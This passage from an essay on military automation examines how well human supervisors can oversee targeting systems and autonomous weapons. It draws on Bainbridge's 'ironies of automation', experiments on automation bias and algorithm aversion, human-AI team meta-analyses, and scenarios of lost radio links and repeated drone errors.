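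People recognized both alarms as false before anyone fired. Together, the three cases are better evidence for giving people time and several sources of information than for relying on one person's common sense.

### The ironies of automation

Petrov had reason to doubt a new system, but a supervisor whose machine has worked well for years has less reason to doubt it and less practice at doing the machine's job. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described how this happens in factories and power plants. Engineers automate a job because they think people do it badly, but they leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate, including rescuing the system when it fails.

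One difficulty is that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, as experiments have shown. This helps explain why drivers become inattentive in partly automated cars. A drone on a 24-hour patrol would need 48 half-hour shifts of supervisors. Alarms help, but someone then has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

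Skills also fade without use. A former expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a beginner again when it fails. An emergency usually takes more skill than normal operation, as it did on Air France 447. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't do this and must act on very little information.

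Bainbridge argued that if a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, a human supervisor can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if engineers installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgment should overrule it. Bainbridge concluded that the supervisor "has been given an impossible task."

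The problem gets worse as the machine improves. Suppose a weapon proposes a wrong target once in 10,000 attacks. A supervisor who reviews 20 attacks a day will see an error about once every 16 months. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful systems might need the most operator training. She suggested simulators and short periods of manual control in each shift. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted operators to learn general ways of solving problems. She also wanted machines to fail obviously, because automatic controls can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too late.

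She argued from earlier studies and practical experience, and did not measure how much worse supervisors become. Airline pilots supervise good automation for long periods with very few disasters, but airlines train them in simulators throughout their careers. Armies would find it harder to keep training thousands of drone operators whose equipment changes every few months.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

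Bainbridge's argument suggests that supervisors will often accept whatever the machine proposes, a tendency called automation bias. Results from experiments on military tasks are more mixed.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and only 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

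Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. It was about 20 percent for those with the least background, rose to 25 percent in the middle and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, and that those who learn more come to understand its limits.

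These differences are modest, and changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was right about half the time. Participants had averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to an adviser.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for the comparison group. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their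 answer when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure is probably too high. They say they looked for cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their 516 cadet trials are about equal to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets got AI advice. If they counted all of those rounds, a cadet who was already right and kept her answer when the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

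The cadets seem less gullible than other people their age. But they were students with almost nothing at stake, and the public had taken the test three years earlier. The experiment also didn't test whether people notice an error when the machine gives no warning, which is a large part of a supervisor's job.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a more realistic study, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments using a close replica of an AI system that helps a military choose targets. According to the abstract, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers found strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the AI's output reduced the aversion. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), summarizing what appears to be the same research, also reports that participants were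 more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, and warns against relying on a single study.

Someone who distrusts a machine isn't necessarily good at spotting its mistakes. A supervisor who rejected a fifth of all proposals at random would seem to distrust the machine but would catch only a fifth of its errors. Explanations for the proposals could also make errors harder to catch if they justify wrong targets as convincingly as right ones.

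Even a fairly good supervisor will reject many valid targets. Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 targets, ten of them wrong, and the supervisor rejects half of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones. She prevents five wrongful attacks but also blocks about 50 legitimate ones. An army hunting trucks could probably accept this, but a ship under missile attack could not.

Standard military procedures can also cause over-reliance, Kahn and colleagues point out, by requiring staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They discuss Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza. According to early reports, its operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. If so, more alert operators would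 have made little difference.

### Whether a pair beats the better partner

Even a supervisor who trusts the machine the right amount overall has to know when it is wrong. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, combined 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI did alone and together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, the pairs did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

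The result depended mainly on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54. Two tasks from one study illustrate the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 percent right | 73 percent | 69 percent |
| Identifying birds | 81 percent right | 73 percent | 90 percent |

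People made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

This is awkward for Scharre, who expects machines to become more accurate than people at many tasks in war but wants people to keep approving targets. If a machine is better than a person at recognizing targets, giving the person the final decision may well lower average accuracy.

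But a supervisor could lower the average score by wrongly overruling a machine in several ordinary cases and still be worth having if she prevented one mass failure. These experiments were not designed to measure that, and they tested AI from before mid-2023. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving people and AI the parts of the task that each does better, as C-RAM does. Only three of the experiments tried this, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance.

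Scharre's own example of a successful partnership was chess. The world champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, and a year later he introduced a form of chess in which each player uses a computer. In 2016 Scharre wrote that such human-machine teams, sometimes called centaurs, were the best players in the world. He acknowledged in a footnote that people added nothing in games that allowed only 30 to 60 seconds per move. He expected that as computers improved, the same would become true of slower games, and eventually of games at any speed.

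That seems to have more or less happened in chess. Magnus Carlsen's record human rating is 2882, while the best programs are rated around 3,600 on computer lists, although the two scales are not exactly comparable. Players in correspondence chess may use programs and have days to think about a move, yet nearly all their games at the top level now end in draws, which suggests that people can rarely improve on what the programs find. But chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board. It shows that human help can become worthless in a stable task, but it is weaker evidence about tasks that keep changing, such as war.

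Machines have also outperformed people in some military planning. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in a September 2025 experiment, people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48 percent of the plans were viable. One AI system took less than a minute, and 97 percent of its plans were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that this system was the best of several, and that Air Force training doesn't usually cover the kind of scenario used. People whose own plans are viable only about half the time may be poor at finding the 3 percent of the machine's plans that aren't, though checking a plan can be easier than making one.

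### Attacks too fast to check

Some attacks come too fast for people to approve each shot, which is why ships' defensive guns have automatic modes. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) says that designers can slow a machine down until people can follow it, but they then lose much of the benefit of using it.

A person supervising a gun in automatic mode often reacts too late to prevent an error. A modern Phalanx gun can fire about 75 rounds a second, so if someone takes two seconds to reach the switch, it can fire about 150 rounds before they stop it. Bainbridge thought that failures lasting only seconds required a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system.

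Speed can also weaken human control in attacks where a person approves every target. In another Air Force experiment, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy*. Officers need to check only the solutions they choose, but they can't properly compare those with the thousands they don't have time to read.

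Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the war with Iran, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and that AI could reduce hours or days of work to seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes him and describes an earlier exercise in which 20 people using the Army's Maven software did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. If 20 people approve as many targets as 2,000 once did, each person is responsible for a hundred times as many. They can check each target carefully only if their commanders give up some of the speed gained from AI.

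Many attacks don't need to be so fast. Scharre points out that soldiers on foot move slowly compared with missiles, so a defender loses little by waiting for a person to approve each shot. A missile can also steer itself to a target that a person has chosen, so the attack has to wait for only one decision.

### When the radio link fails

A supervisor also needs to see what the weapon is doing and be able to stop it. On a ship or a base, operators can stop it through a cable connection or switch off its power by hand. Operators of a distant drone depend on a radio link and on the drone's own software. Scharre warns that a hacker could make such a weapon attack the wrong targets and lock out its operators at the same time.

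He describes three ways in which an uncrewed vehicle could behave when it loses contact:

| Setting | Targets it may attack | How it may defend itself |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Only those people approved beforehand | Jamming and other nonlethal means |
| Fail-dangerous | Only those people approved beforehand | Limited lethal force |
| Fail-deadly | New ones it finds by itself | Lethal force |

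Even the fail-safe setting can lead to a terrible mistake. The F-15E crew had an approved target over Serbia, and if their weapon had lost its link on the way, it would have continued toward the church. A rule permitting self-defense can also lead to mistaken killings, because the Patriot crew that killed two British airmen thought they were defending themselves. A fail-deadly drone becomes a fully autonomous weapon when it loses its link, so nobody can correct its mistakes.

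Scharre thinks militaries can often avoid this choice. Jamming seldom blocks all communication, and some links resist it, although they carry less data over shorter distances. People in a vehicle or aircraft behind the drones could use such a link to approve targets. This keeps a person in the loop but closer to the enemy, one of the dangers drones are supposed to remove.

### Preventing the first error and stopping the next

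A supervisor who is poor at preventing a weapon's first error may still be good at stopping it from making many more. Suppose 50 drones, each carrying eight missiles, have a fault that makes them choose only wrong targets. They attack one at a time, and their supervisor has a one-in-five chance of recognizing each wrong target before the drone fires. Once she recognizes one, she grounds the whole fleet.

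The supervisor has a 20 percent chance of preventing the first wrong attack. But on average, four wrong attacks happen before she stops the drones, compared with 400 if nobody is watching. The chance of 20 or more is about 1 percent. So a supervisor who misses most errors can still prevent most of the harm from a repeating fault.

The example assumes she has a separate chance to recognize each error. If she misreads the same misleading picture every time, she may approve all 400. If the drones all fire within a few seconds, at least 50 missiles are in the air before she can react. If the drones' errors are unrelated, stopping one does little to prevent the next.

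Scharre credits people with preventing many more Patriot shootdowns after the two in 2003. That is plausible, but commanders took precautions after the loss of the British Tornado, and a different fault still led to the Navy pilot's death ten days later. Aviation regulators had a similar chance to prevent a second Boeing 737 MAX crash after the first, but they let the plane keep flying.

Supervisors can only stop a repeated error if they find out about the first one. The Patriot had no sensors that could detect that it had destroyed a friendly aircraft, but people soon knew the Tornado was missing. A mistake behind enemy lines may go unnoticed, so armies could have each drone send back a picture of its target for someone to examine before the drone attacks again. This would take time and require a working communications link, and the person checking would need to know what the right target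 looked like.
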